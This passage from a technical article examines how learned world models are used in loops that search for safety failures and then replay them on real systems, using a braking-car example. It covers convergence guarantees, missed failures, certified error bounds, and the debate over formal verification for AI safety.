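The spacing can be much smaller than 0.05. In the example with $L = 1.2$ and 20 steps, it is only 0.0022 even if retraining fits the data perfectly, which leaves room for about 200,000 points when $d = 2$. This is a worst case, in which each replay corrects the model only in a tiny region. Real models often generalise much better. For example, one recorded stop from 20 m/s can correct the braking rate at every speed.

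The bound also says nothing about missed failures.

### Which loops meet the assumptions

Most published loops stop before the bound matters, but checking its assumptions shows which loops could go on producing false alarms.

| Loop | Can its models fit the system? | Keeps all data? | Same result on every replay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box checking | yes, if the bound on states is correct | yes | yes, by assumption |
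| ARIsTEO | only if the user's equation suits the system | yes | yes, on its simulators |
| FReaK | rarely exactly | yes | yes, on its simulators |
| FalConN | plausibly, if the system is smooth | yes | yes, on its simulator |
| Neural hybrid automaton | only if it has enough modes | no, last five runs | yes, on its simulator |
| World-VLA-Loop | unknown | yes | no, physical robot |

Black-box checking needs neither a margin nor a Lipschitz constant, because its systems have finitely many states. None of the other loops has a margin. ARIsTEO, FReaK and FalConN accept any negative robustness value as a violation, so they can keep replaying near misses. But a loop with a margin would ignore shallow violations, some of which might be real.

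A small $L$ is harder to ensure. Kötz and colleagues require FalConN's network to be Lipschitz so that its differential equation has a unique solution, but they set no limit on the constant. With a constant of 1 per second, the distance between two traces of a differential equation can grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, in 20 seconds. Systems that damp disturbances are much easier to handle. If $L$ is below 1, a false alarm requires a one-step error of at least $m(1-L)$, however long the run.

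Some systems have no finite $L$. In one of Aguilar Martín's simulators, a cart stops instantly when it hits a wall, so two almost identical states can lead to very different speeds. A smooth network can only approximate this jump. If its prediction changes by 4.2 between states 0.01 apart, its $L$ is at least 420, and over 20 steps $e$ would be around $10^{-50}$.

*Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems* (Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2014) shows how a search can go wrong at such a jump. Their tool builds counterexamples from short simulated segments with gaps between them, then refines its abstraction to shrink the gaps. They prove that the segments converge to a real violation if the system's motion depends continuously on where it starts.

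Their example of a system without this property is a point that moves right at speed 1 and up at speed 2 until it reaches the line $x + y = 4$, where it stops forever. The unsafe region is beyond the line. One segment can end just before the line and the next can start just after it, so the gap between them can shrink toward zero even though the real point never crosses. The tool reports a violation only after simulating the whole run without gaps, so it would not report a violation here.

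The elimination argument fails when traces are noisy, because even the correct model will not match them exactly. Noise also raises the minimum gap between prediction and trace that counts as evidence against a model. In Fremont and colleagues' repeated simulations of one track test, for example, a gap of 1 metre would not have shown that a model was wrong.

Discarding data, as the neural hybrid automaton does, removes the limit on the number of false alarms, because old ones can come back.

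### When no model fits

If the model class is too small, the loop may keep producing false alarms forever, even on a safe system. Suppose a heater must keep a room below 19 degrees on its low setting and warm it to at least 21 on its high setting. The real heater gives 16 and 24 degrees, so it meets both requirements. But if the model can only predict one temperature for both settings, it will violate at least one requirement however often it is retrained, and each counterexample will fail to reproduce on the real heater.

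A model causes a false alarm on the high setting if it predicts a temperature below 21, and on the low setting if it predicts 19 or more. Every temperature meets at least one of these conditions, so every model in the class causes a false alarm, and more data can only change which temperature it predicts. If the setting is added to the model's inputs, one run on each setting is enough to solve the problem.

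Refitting can also end a false alarm by making the model worse elsewhere. ARIsTEO's straight-line car model needed three replays at full throttle before it predicted a speed below the limit. By then it predicted 59.8 km/h at half throttle, where the car actually reaches 70 km/h, and an underestimate like this can hide a failure.

FReaK is similarly limited because its linear models rarely match a nonlinear system exactly. Kötz and colleagues point out that the standard fitting method works poorly on systems that have several resting states or repeating cycles.

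A large enough model class isn't sufficient either, because training may fail to find the right model in it. Aguilar Martín had language models write programs that predict a simulator's next state. When the data included contacts with a wall or an angular stop, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When a moving point instead stuck to a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts recovered the region's rule, even though the data included contacts. The programs most often used a threshold on a single coordinate, although a short program could have described the region exactly.

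Engineers can at least detect a poor fit, because the error on the stored data stays high after retraining. They then need a larger model class or a better training method.

### Ross and Bagnell's theorem

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gives a guarantee that holds even if the model class does not contain the real system. Its loop, a version of the DAgger algorithm, looks for a policy with a low total cost.

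1. Compute a good policy for the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system. Half comes from running this policy, and half from an exploration distribution $\nu$, a fixed way of choosing states and actions, for instance by following an expert.
3. Add the data to everything collected so far, fit a new model and repeat.

The policy's own runs are essential because a policy can reach states that other data rarely include. In Aguilar Martín's cart simulator, 1.14% of random runs hit the wall when it is 8 units away. The chance that 40 random runs all miss it is $(1-0.0114)^{40}$, or 63%, and if they do, a model trained on them will not include the wall. A planner using such a model drove into the wall in every episode and earned 0.02 instead of 17.77. A single recorded run of that planner would have revealed the error.

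After $N$ rounds, Theorem 4.1 states that for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$J_\mu(\hat\pi) \le J_\mu(\bar\pi) \le J_\mu(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{oc}^{\pi'} + c_\nu^{\pi'} H\left[\bar\epsilon_{mdl} + \bar\epsilon_{rgt}\right].$$

- $J_\mu(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ on the real system from the start distribution $\mu$. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1.
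- $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from all the rounds, and $\bar\pi$ picks one of those policies at random at the start of each run.
- $\bar\epsilon_{oc}^{\pi'}$ is the planning error. It measures how much better $\pi'$ does than the loop's policies when both run in the learned models, averaged over the rounds.
- $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi'$ visits a state and action and how often $\nu$ does.
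- $H = \gamma C_{rng}/(1-\gamma)^2$ converts model error into cost, where $C_{rng}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of one step.
- $\bar\epsilon_{mdl}$ is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on the data distribution from all the rounds. The error is the $L_1$ distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, which ranges from 0 to 2.
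- $\bar\epsilon_{rgt}$ is the average regret, meaning how much worse the loop's successive models did than the best single model in hindsight.

A no-regret learning algorithm makes the last term shrink to zero, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. These algorithms exist for many models that are simple to fit, such as linear regression, but training a neural network usually doesn't come with this guarantee.

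Given a good planner and enough rounds, either the loop finds a policy nearly as good as any that $\nu$ covers well, or no model in the class fits the collected data. In the second case, the engineers need a better model class. A method that trains only once on data from $\nu$ has no such guarantee, because its model can fit that data well and still lead to a terrible policy.

### The helicopter experiments

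Ross and Bagnell tested the loop with linear models on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The tasks were to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel", four circles with the nose always pointing at the centre. Random forces disturbed the helicopter, and in one version of the hovering task the controls also took effect one step late. The models could not represent this delay from the current state.

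The experiments used three exploration distributions: states near the desired path, an expert controller's runs, and the same controller's runs with noise added to its controls. On the hovering tasks, DAgger collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds, or for 100 rounds in the version with the delay. It learned to hover well with all three distributions, while training once on the same amount of exploration data worked with only one distribution in each version. DAgger eventually did better than the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation that was less accurate far from the hovering position.

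Ross and Bagnell also tested an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses the expert's data only in the first round and then collects data only from its own policies. It improved on its first policy but then stopped improving, which they attribute to the lack of further exploration data. After 50 rounds of equal size, the expert's data would make up only 2% of the total, and a model that cannot fit everything may fit that 2% less accurately in order to fit the rest. On the funnel, Abbeel and Ng's method improved only slightly, while DAgger again did well with all three distributions.

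Most replay loops resemble the method that plateaued. FalConN, for example, starts with one random run and then adds only the runs that its own search selects. With continued exploration, it might also find failures in regions that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

### Searching for failures instead of low costs

The theorem also applies to a search for failures if the "policy" chooses the disturbances or test inputs and tries to make the system fail. Let $P(\pi)$ be the chance that the real system fails when strategy $\pi$ chooses the inputs, with later failures counting slightly less because of $\gamma$. A run can fail only once, so no state can be worth more than 1, and the same proof works with the smaller factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$:

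$$P(\hat\pi) \ge P(\bar\pi) \ge P(\pi') - \bar\epsilon_{oc}^{\pi'} - c_\nu^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left[\bar\epsilon_{mdl} + \bar\epsilon_{rgt}\right].$$

If some strategy $\pi'$ often makes the system fail, the loop's own strategies must also make it fail fairly often, averaged over the rounds. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is 5, the search is perfect and the two model terms total 0.001. The loss is then at most $5 \times 99 \times 0.001$, or about 0.5. If $\pi'$ makes the system fail 60% of the time, the loop's strategies must make it fail at least 10% of the time on average. But if the highest achievable failure rate is one in a thousand, the result guarantees nothing until the two model terms total less than about two in a million.

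This is not a worst-case guarantee. If a crash requires one exact sequence of inputs and $\nu$ spreads its samples over a continuous range, $\nu$ has zero probability of sampling that sequence, and the ratio $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is infinite. The result therefore covers only failures that a range of inputs can cause, and it weakens as that range shrinks. For example, a strategy that spreads its visits evenly over one thousandth of what $\nu$ covers has a ratio of 1,000.

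The guarantee also covers the best policy and the average over all rounds, but not necessarily the last policy. Ross and Bagnell can bound the last policy's cost only if the states that successive policies visit settle into a stable distribution, and they do not guarantee that this happens. A final round without failures is therefore weak evidence by itself that the last policy is good.

The $L_1$ distance causes another problem for the deterministic simulators in earlier sections. If a car stops in 33.4 m and a deterministic model predicts 33.3 m, the two distributions do not overlap, so the model gets the maximum error of 2. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee, even though the prediction is off by only 0.1 m.

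*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) measures error more usefully, by comparing the value of the predicted next state with the value of the true one. A state's value is the total penalty expected from there on. If the limit is 40 m, stops of 33.3 m and 33.4 m have almost the same value, but stops of 39.9 m and 40.1 m do not.

They illustrate this with two models of a system in which one choice, at state A, decides whether the agent ends up in a bad state. One model is correct at A and wrong everywhere else, while the other is wrong only at A. The second has the lower prediction error, so ordinary fitting selects it, although it leads to the wrong choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a similar mismatch in experiments by Lambert and colleagues, who found correlations as low as 0.07 between how well a model fitted the data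 and how much reward its policy earned on a simulated running robot.

### Newer guarantees

Recent methods come closer to guaranteeing accuracy where it matters by keeping every model that fits the data, similar to keeping the list of candidates above.

In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) include an adversary, such as another driver who refuses to let a car merge. In each episode, their algorithm chooses a policy for the car using the most favourable plausible model, then chooses the adversary's behaviour using the least favourable one. They prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero.

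Such an average can hide repeated failures. A system that violated its requirement by the same amount in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy the guarantee, even though it would fail 100 times in the first 10,000 episodes and continue failing indefinitely. Their bound on lost reward also contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 and 20 steps, that factor is at least $2.2^{20}$, or about 7 million.

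Other work chooses runs specifically to make the model accurate. *ActSafe* (2024) picks the policy with the most uncertain predictions among those it can show to be safe, and bounds the number of samples it needs. It assumes the system can restart after every episode.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for restarts. Its method chooses a plan that is safe under every plausible model and leads to a state with uncertain predictions under at least one of them. If the system reaches that state, the method gets new data there. If the system ends up somewhere else, the difference shows that the model used for the plan was wrong. The method learns something either way, as a replay loop does from a false alarm.

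Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time. They give another version that learns only as much as a task requires. The proof assumes a known bound on how complicated the real dynamics can be, which plays a similar role to the bound on the number of states in black-box checking. It also assumes that the noise is bounded, and the tolerance cannot be smaller than a multiple of the noise bound.

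The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs. For one common class of very smooth functions, the paper's method comes close to this bound, so no general method could use far fewer samples. For a class of rougher functions, the gap is larger.

The method can't discover safe behaviour that is reachable only by trying unsafe behaviour first. A replay loop on a simulator doesn't have this restriction, because a crash there does no damage.

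## What a finished loop shows about the real system

The convergence results limit how long a replay loop can run, but they don't establish what its outcome shows about the real system. That depends on why the loop stopped. A replay that confirms a failure shows that the real system can fail. If the loop stopped because the model passed verification and left no counterexample to replay, the result applies only to the model, and extending it to the real system takes extra assumptions.

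### A confirmed failure

If the real car runs past its 40 m limit in a replay, it has broken the requirement, however bad the model was, because the model was only used to find the test. This conclusion still depends on the replay starting from an allowed state and the instruments measuring the distance correctly. Engineers also have to care about the requirement as written. For example, replays confirmed FalConN's counterexamples to the magnet's settling requirements, but no controller could have followed such rapid changes in the reference.

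A replay confirms a fault only in the system it was run on. If a failure was confirmed in a simulator, only another replay on hardware can show whether the physical machine has the same fault.

### A model that passes

The car in the running example brakes at 6 m/s². After the replay from 20 m/s, the retrained network predicts the correct deceleration at 16 and 20 m/s. Suppose the car can now also start at 25 m/s, a speed with no recorded runs, where the network predicts 9 m/s².

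| Start speed | Deceleration in the network | Predicted stop | Real stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 6 m/s² | 21.3 m | 21.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |
| 25 m/s | 9 m/s² | 34.7 m | 52.1 m |

All three predicted stopping distances are under 40 m, so the model checker finds no counterexample and there is nothing to replay. The loop ends with the verdict that the car is safe, although the real car overshoots by 12 m every time it starts at 25 m/s. The proof is still valid, because a car that braked the way the network predicts would stop in time.

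Running the loop for longer doesn't help, because it corrects only false alarms. Suppose a network is wrong about 20 start states, with 10 false alarms and 10 missed failures. After the loop replays and corrects the false alarms, the network makes half as many errors and passes the verification it failed before, but all 10 missed failures remain. A video model that predicts success whatever the robot does would pass in the first round.

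Some safety proofs rely on an explicit assumption that the model matches the real system. Wu et al., for example, assume that the system's true dynamics are a neural network given to the verifier. Without that assumption, their proofs cover only the network.

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with computer-checked proofs. Its system, AWM, plays puzzle games without being told the rules or goals. It writes down the rules it infers and translates them into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The real system here is the game software. Pan and colleagues made two levels unwinnable by setting the action limit just below the number of actions needed to win.

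In all six runs, AWM proved that no legal sequence of actions wins within the budget, and this was true of the game each time. But the proofs worked by giving a minimum cost for any win, and in two runs this minimum was too high. Lean accepted those two proofs as well, because they followed correctly from the incorrect rules AWM had learned.

In both cases, somebody who knew the answer had to tell AWM that a more efficient way to win existed, which meant its model had left something out. AWM then revised its rules and proved the right minimum. A replay loop gets no such feedback when its model misses a failure.

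### Looking for missed failures

FReaK and FalConN replay the model's least safe trace even when the model predicts that it is safe. That rule would work here. The network's longest predicted stop is the 34.7 m from 25 m/s, so the loop would replay that stop in the real car and find the failure. But the rule could miss the failure if the network's error were larger. If the network had learned 10 m/s² instead of 9, it would predict 31.3 m from 25 m/s, and the loop would replay the stop from 20 m/s instead.

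Random tests don't depend on the model's predictions. If their start speeds are drawn evenly from 0 to 25 m/s, each test has about a 12% chance of starting above 21.9 m/s, where the real car always fails. Twenty-three tests therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If only one start in a million fails, a 95% chance requires about three million tests.

Engineers can learn more from each random test by comparing the whole trace with the prediction, instead of checking only whether the car stopped in time. Suppose the network predicts a deceleration of 9 m/s² at every speed above 21 m/s. From 21.5 m/s, it predicts that the car will stop in 25.7 m, but the real car takes 38.5 m. The car still passes the test, but the difference reveals the error that hides the failure at 25 m/s.

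Training on exploration data, as Ross and Bagnell's loop does, reduces the bias towards correcting only false alarms but can't remove it. A flexible network can fit the stop from 21.5 m/s and still mispredict the stop from 25 m/s. Black-box checking rules out missed failures, given a bound on the number of states, but the number of tests can grow exponentially, as the combination lock shows.

### When a proof carries over to the real system

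A proof about the model also covers the real system if the model's one-step error has a known limit and the proof allows for errors of that size. Let $X$ be a region of states, and suppose that

$$\|f(s,a) - \hat f(s,a)\| \le \epsilon$$

for every state $s$ in $X$ and every allowed input $a$. Then each step of the real system inside $X$ can be written as

$$s_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t, a_t) + d_t, \qquad \|d_t\| \le \epsilon.$$

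The real system behaves like the model with a small push $d_t$ added at every step. The pushes are unknown, so the verifier has to check the model under every possible sequence of them. If all the resulting traces are safe, the real trace is too, because it is one of them.

The error limit has to hold at every state the real system can reach, and nobody knows in advance which states those are. But if the verifier also proves that every pushed trace stays inside $X$, the real system stays there too. It starts in $X$, so the verifier has covered its first step. That step ends in $X$, so the verifier has also covered the second, and so on.

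For the car, the error limit is simpler to set on the deceleration. If the network is within 0.5 m/s² of the truth at 20 m/s, the verifier has to allow for braking as weak as 5.5 m/s². The car then needs 36.4 m to stop and still passes. At 25 m/s the network is wrong by 3 m/s², so any correct error limit there is at least 3 m/s². With such a limit, the verifier has to consider braking at 6 m/s², so it finds the missed 52.1 m stop and reports it as a counterexample that the loop can replay.

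The drawback is more false alarms. With a single limit of 3 m/s² for all speeds, the verifier would have to include braking at 3 m/s² from 16 m/s. Stopping would then take 42.7 m, so even the slowest start would fail. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* lets the limit vary across the region, which avoids this problem. Errors can also build up over many steps, so even a small one-step error may be too large for a useful proof.

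### Certifying the error

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* describes a way to prove such a limit. The method divides the region into boxes, and in each box it replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation plus a guaranteed range for what the approximation leaves out. A network verifier then looks for a point in the box where the network could be more than $\epsilon$ away from the true dynamics. If it finds one, the method computes the true dynamics at that point. This shows either that the error is too large or that the linear approximation was too rough, in which case the method splits the box.

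This is how the method found 29 counterexamples in a network with a mean squared error of only 0.002. The network predicts 50 future states of a two-variable system, and each predicted value had to be within 0.1 of the true one. A mean squared error of 0.002 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half the tolerance.

The figure of 29 counterexamples overstates the problem, because the method counts each wrong output separately and all 29 come from two start states. Both are near a corner of the region, where training data are often thin. The method certified 99.03% of the region, and engineers could use the network in that part if they also proved that the system never enters the rest. The percentage measures area, so without such a proof the system might still spend most of its time in the other 0.97%.

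The method has to know something about the true dynamics, and it can use any of the following:

- a formula with limits on its second derivatives, from which the method can work out how far a linear approximation may be off
- linear functions that are known to lie above and below the true dynamics in each box
- a trusted Lipschitz constant, together with the true next state at the centre of each box

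In the test with 29 counterexamples, the researchers had the exact solution of the equations. Knowing the equations helps a lot. The method certified a network for a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds.

Engineers who have only a Lipschitz constant would have to measure the real system at the centre of every box. Suppose the error at each centre is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.1, and the network and the real system can each change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A box can then extend only 0.025 from its centre. A region with sides of length 1 needs 400 measurements in two dimensions and 64 million in six.

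A certificate also applies only to the dynamics it compares the network with. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then trained a much smaller network to imitate it. After 89 hours of checking, they had a guarantee that the small network stays within 0.6 of the large one. The guarantee doesn't cover how closely either network follows the Lorenz equations.

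### Why the bound can't come from the same data

When nobody has the equations, an error limit can be set from the recorded data, as VELM does for its margins, but this method fails for the car. The retrained network fits the stops from 16 and 20 m/s exactly, so the largest recorded error is zero, while the true error at 25 m/s is 3 m/s². Setting a limit for untried speeds requires knowing how the car brakes at those speeds, which is what the model was supposed to provide.

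Pan and colleagues use a condition that looks much easier to meet. They prove that if a win within a resource limit is impossible in the model, it is also impossible in the game, provided the model can reproduce, step by step, every winning sequence that uses the least of that resource. If the game could be won within the limit, the model would contain that win too, contradicting the proof. For safety, the equivalent would be a model that can reproduce at least one failure whenever the real system has any. Such a model could be wrong about nearly everything else. But checking the condition directly is still circular, because engineers would have to know the failures that the proof is meant to rule out.

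In one small puzzle game, Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting all 52,500 transitions between the 7,500 configurations from the game's engine and checking the proof against all of them. Continuous systems have too many states to check this way, so engineers need an assumption from outside the data.

Known physics can provide an upper limit on the car's braking. If the engineers know that braking doesn't get stronger with speed, it can't exceed 6 m/s² at 25 m/s, so the network's prediction of 9 m/s² must be wrong. This is enough to reject the network, but to prove that some other speed is safe, they would also need a lower limit on the braking.

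A Lipschitz constant gives both upper and lower limits on the deceleration. Suppose the deceleration can change by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Since it was measured at 6 m/s² at 20 m/s, it must be between 5 and 7 m/s² at 25 m/s. Even at 7 m/s² the car would need 44.6 m to stop, which proves the failure without a replay. But the engineers can't get the constant from the recorded stops alone, because those stops suggest that deceleration doesn't depend on speed at all. That is true of this car but would be wrong for one whose brakes fade at high speed.

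Statistical assumptions are a third option. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a margin that holds with a chosen probability, but the guarantee lapses if the policy or the conditions change.

Engineers who check the learned model against a more detailed model still have to ask whether the detailed model is accurate. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software written by AI agents, makes this point about any model that is expanded to cover more of the world. In one of its examples, the designers of a security test believed the test was isolated from real systems, but because of a misconfiguration it wasn't. The paper concludes that testing can narrow the gap between a model and the world but can't certify that the gap is closed, unless engineers explicitly limit which part of the world they mean.

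All of this also assumes the state contains everything that matters. If a wet road halves the braking and the state doesn't record wetness, the error limit has to cover both wet and dry roads. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that a learned state can predict reward well enough and still lack a variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

### What test runs can establish

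Random tests can support a claim about the real system without any model. As with physical replays, if $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 300 runs, that limit is about 1%.

This rate applies only to the mix of conditions from which the runs came, and a search for counterexamples doesn't sample that mix. Suppose the car starts equally often at 16, 20 and 25 m/s and always fails at 25. If a loop replays 300 counterexamples from the two lower speeds, all of them may be false alarms, yet the car still fails in a third of real drives. Safe replays of a search's worst cases would be more reassuring than safe random runs if the model correctly predicted where the car is in danger, but the engineers are still trying to find out whether it does.

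The system also has to stay the same. If engineers change the braking software after 200 runs, those runs tested a different system. Retraining the policy that drives the car causes the same problem, but retraining the learned model doesn't, because the car's failure rate doesn't depend on that model.

A small risk at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the real system leaves the model's error margin with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 200 steps, the chance that it does so at least once can be as high as $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.18. Once the system leaves the margin, the proof no longer covers what happens next, though the system may not crash.

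To get the risk for a 200-step run down to 1%, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 20,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 60,000 independent steps without an excursion, but consecutive steps of one run are hardly independent. It is better to count whole runs, because then only the runs need to be independent. If the system stays within the margin throughout 300 independent runs, which also total 60,000 steps, the risk per run is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

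### The dispute over guarantees from world models

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for much larger systems, including advanced AI. In an approach called guaranteed safe AI, a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Delgrange extends this approach to agents that learn their world model as they go.

To deal with missed failures, Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep estimating how reliable the model is in each place, rather than accept every prediction of safety. It would mark the warehouse robot's rarely used shortcut as uncertified until it had enough data on it. The agent could also keep every plausible model and accept a new policy only if it improved on the old one under all of them. This would have helped the car at 25 m/s, since the data included no stops at that speed. But Delgrange admits that current estimates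 of model error are conservative and often assume either a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. An agent that keeps changing its policy satisfies neither assumption.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification for AI safety is oversold, because proofs apply to fully specified systems of symbols and the physical world isn't one. In one of the post's examples, the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. An analysis cited by Dickson attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so the proof didn't cover the other 80%.

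Dickson also objects that predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body over years, while the leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of its starting state. And a buyer who has a proof about a machine would still have to check that the proof describes the machine they received.

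One reply to Dickson's post objects that it attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. One proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower goal than proving that any given DNA sequence is harmless. This seems right. The world model for such a machine wouldn't have to include the human body, because the machine would only need to refuse listed sequences. It would still let through a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

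In the discussion under the post, Steve Omohundro, whose joint proposal with Max Tegmark was one of those Dickson criticized, replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. He adds that the basic laws of physics behind everyday experience are already known. Another commenter answers that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but not a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, since that would require a model of every system it might affect. A third points out that engineers use approximations tested for one application, rather than models derived from fundamental physics, and overbuild to absorb whatever the approximations miss.

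Overbuilding is an informal version of verifying a model under an error limit. It works when engineers have enough experience to know how large the error can be, which they can't derive from fundamental physics for a worn tyre on a wet road. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world people can describe with an error limit they have good reason to trust. This seems feasible for a levitating magnet or a train's brakes. For the effects of DNA on the body, the sceptical talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* puts the missing knowledge at "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

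AI has become much better at proving theorems since 2024. Omohundro cited predictions that it would reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it has gone well past that. Pan and colleagues mention a recently reported resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would help much with building the models. AWM is some evidence against that doubt, because it worked out the rules of 25 unfamiliar games well enough for Lean to replay a win on all 183 levels. However, each game is a deterministic program with exact rules, which is the easiest kind of world to model.

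The British funding agency ARIA has also redirected a large research programme, which originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) writes that international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and verification, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme also takes up Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them.

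Ammann also wants systems to check whether their observations still fit the model while they run. Such a check would show almost immediately that the car was slowing at 6 m/s² instead of 9. The engineers would know that the proof no longer applied, but a car that had started braking at 25 m/s would still need 52 m to stop.
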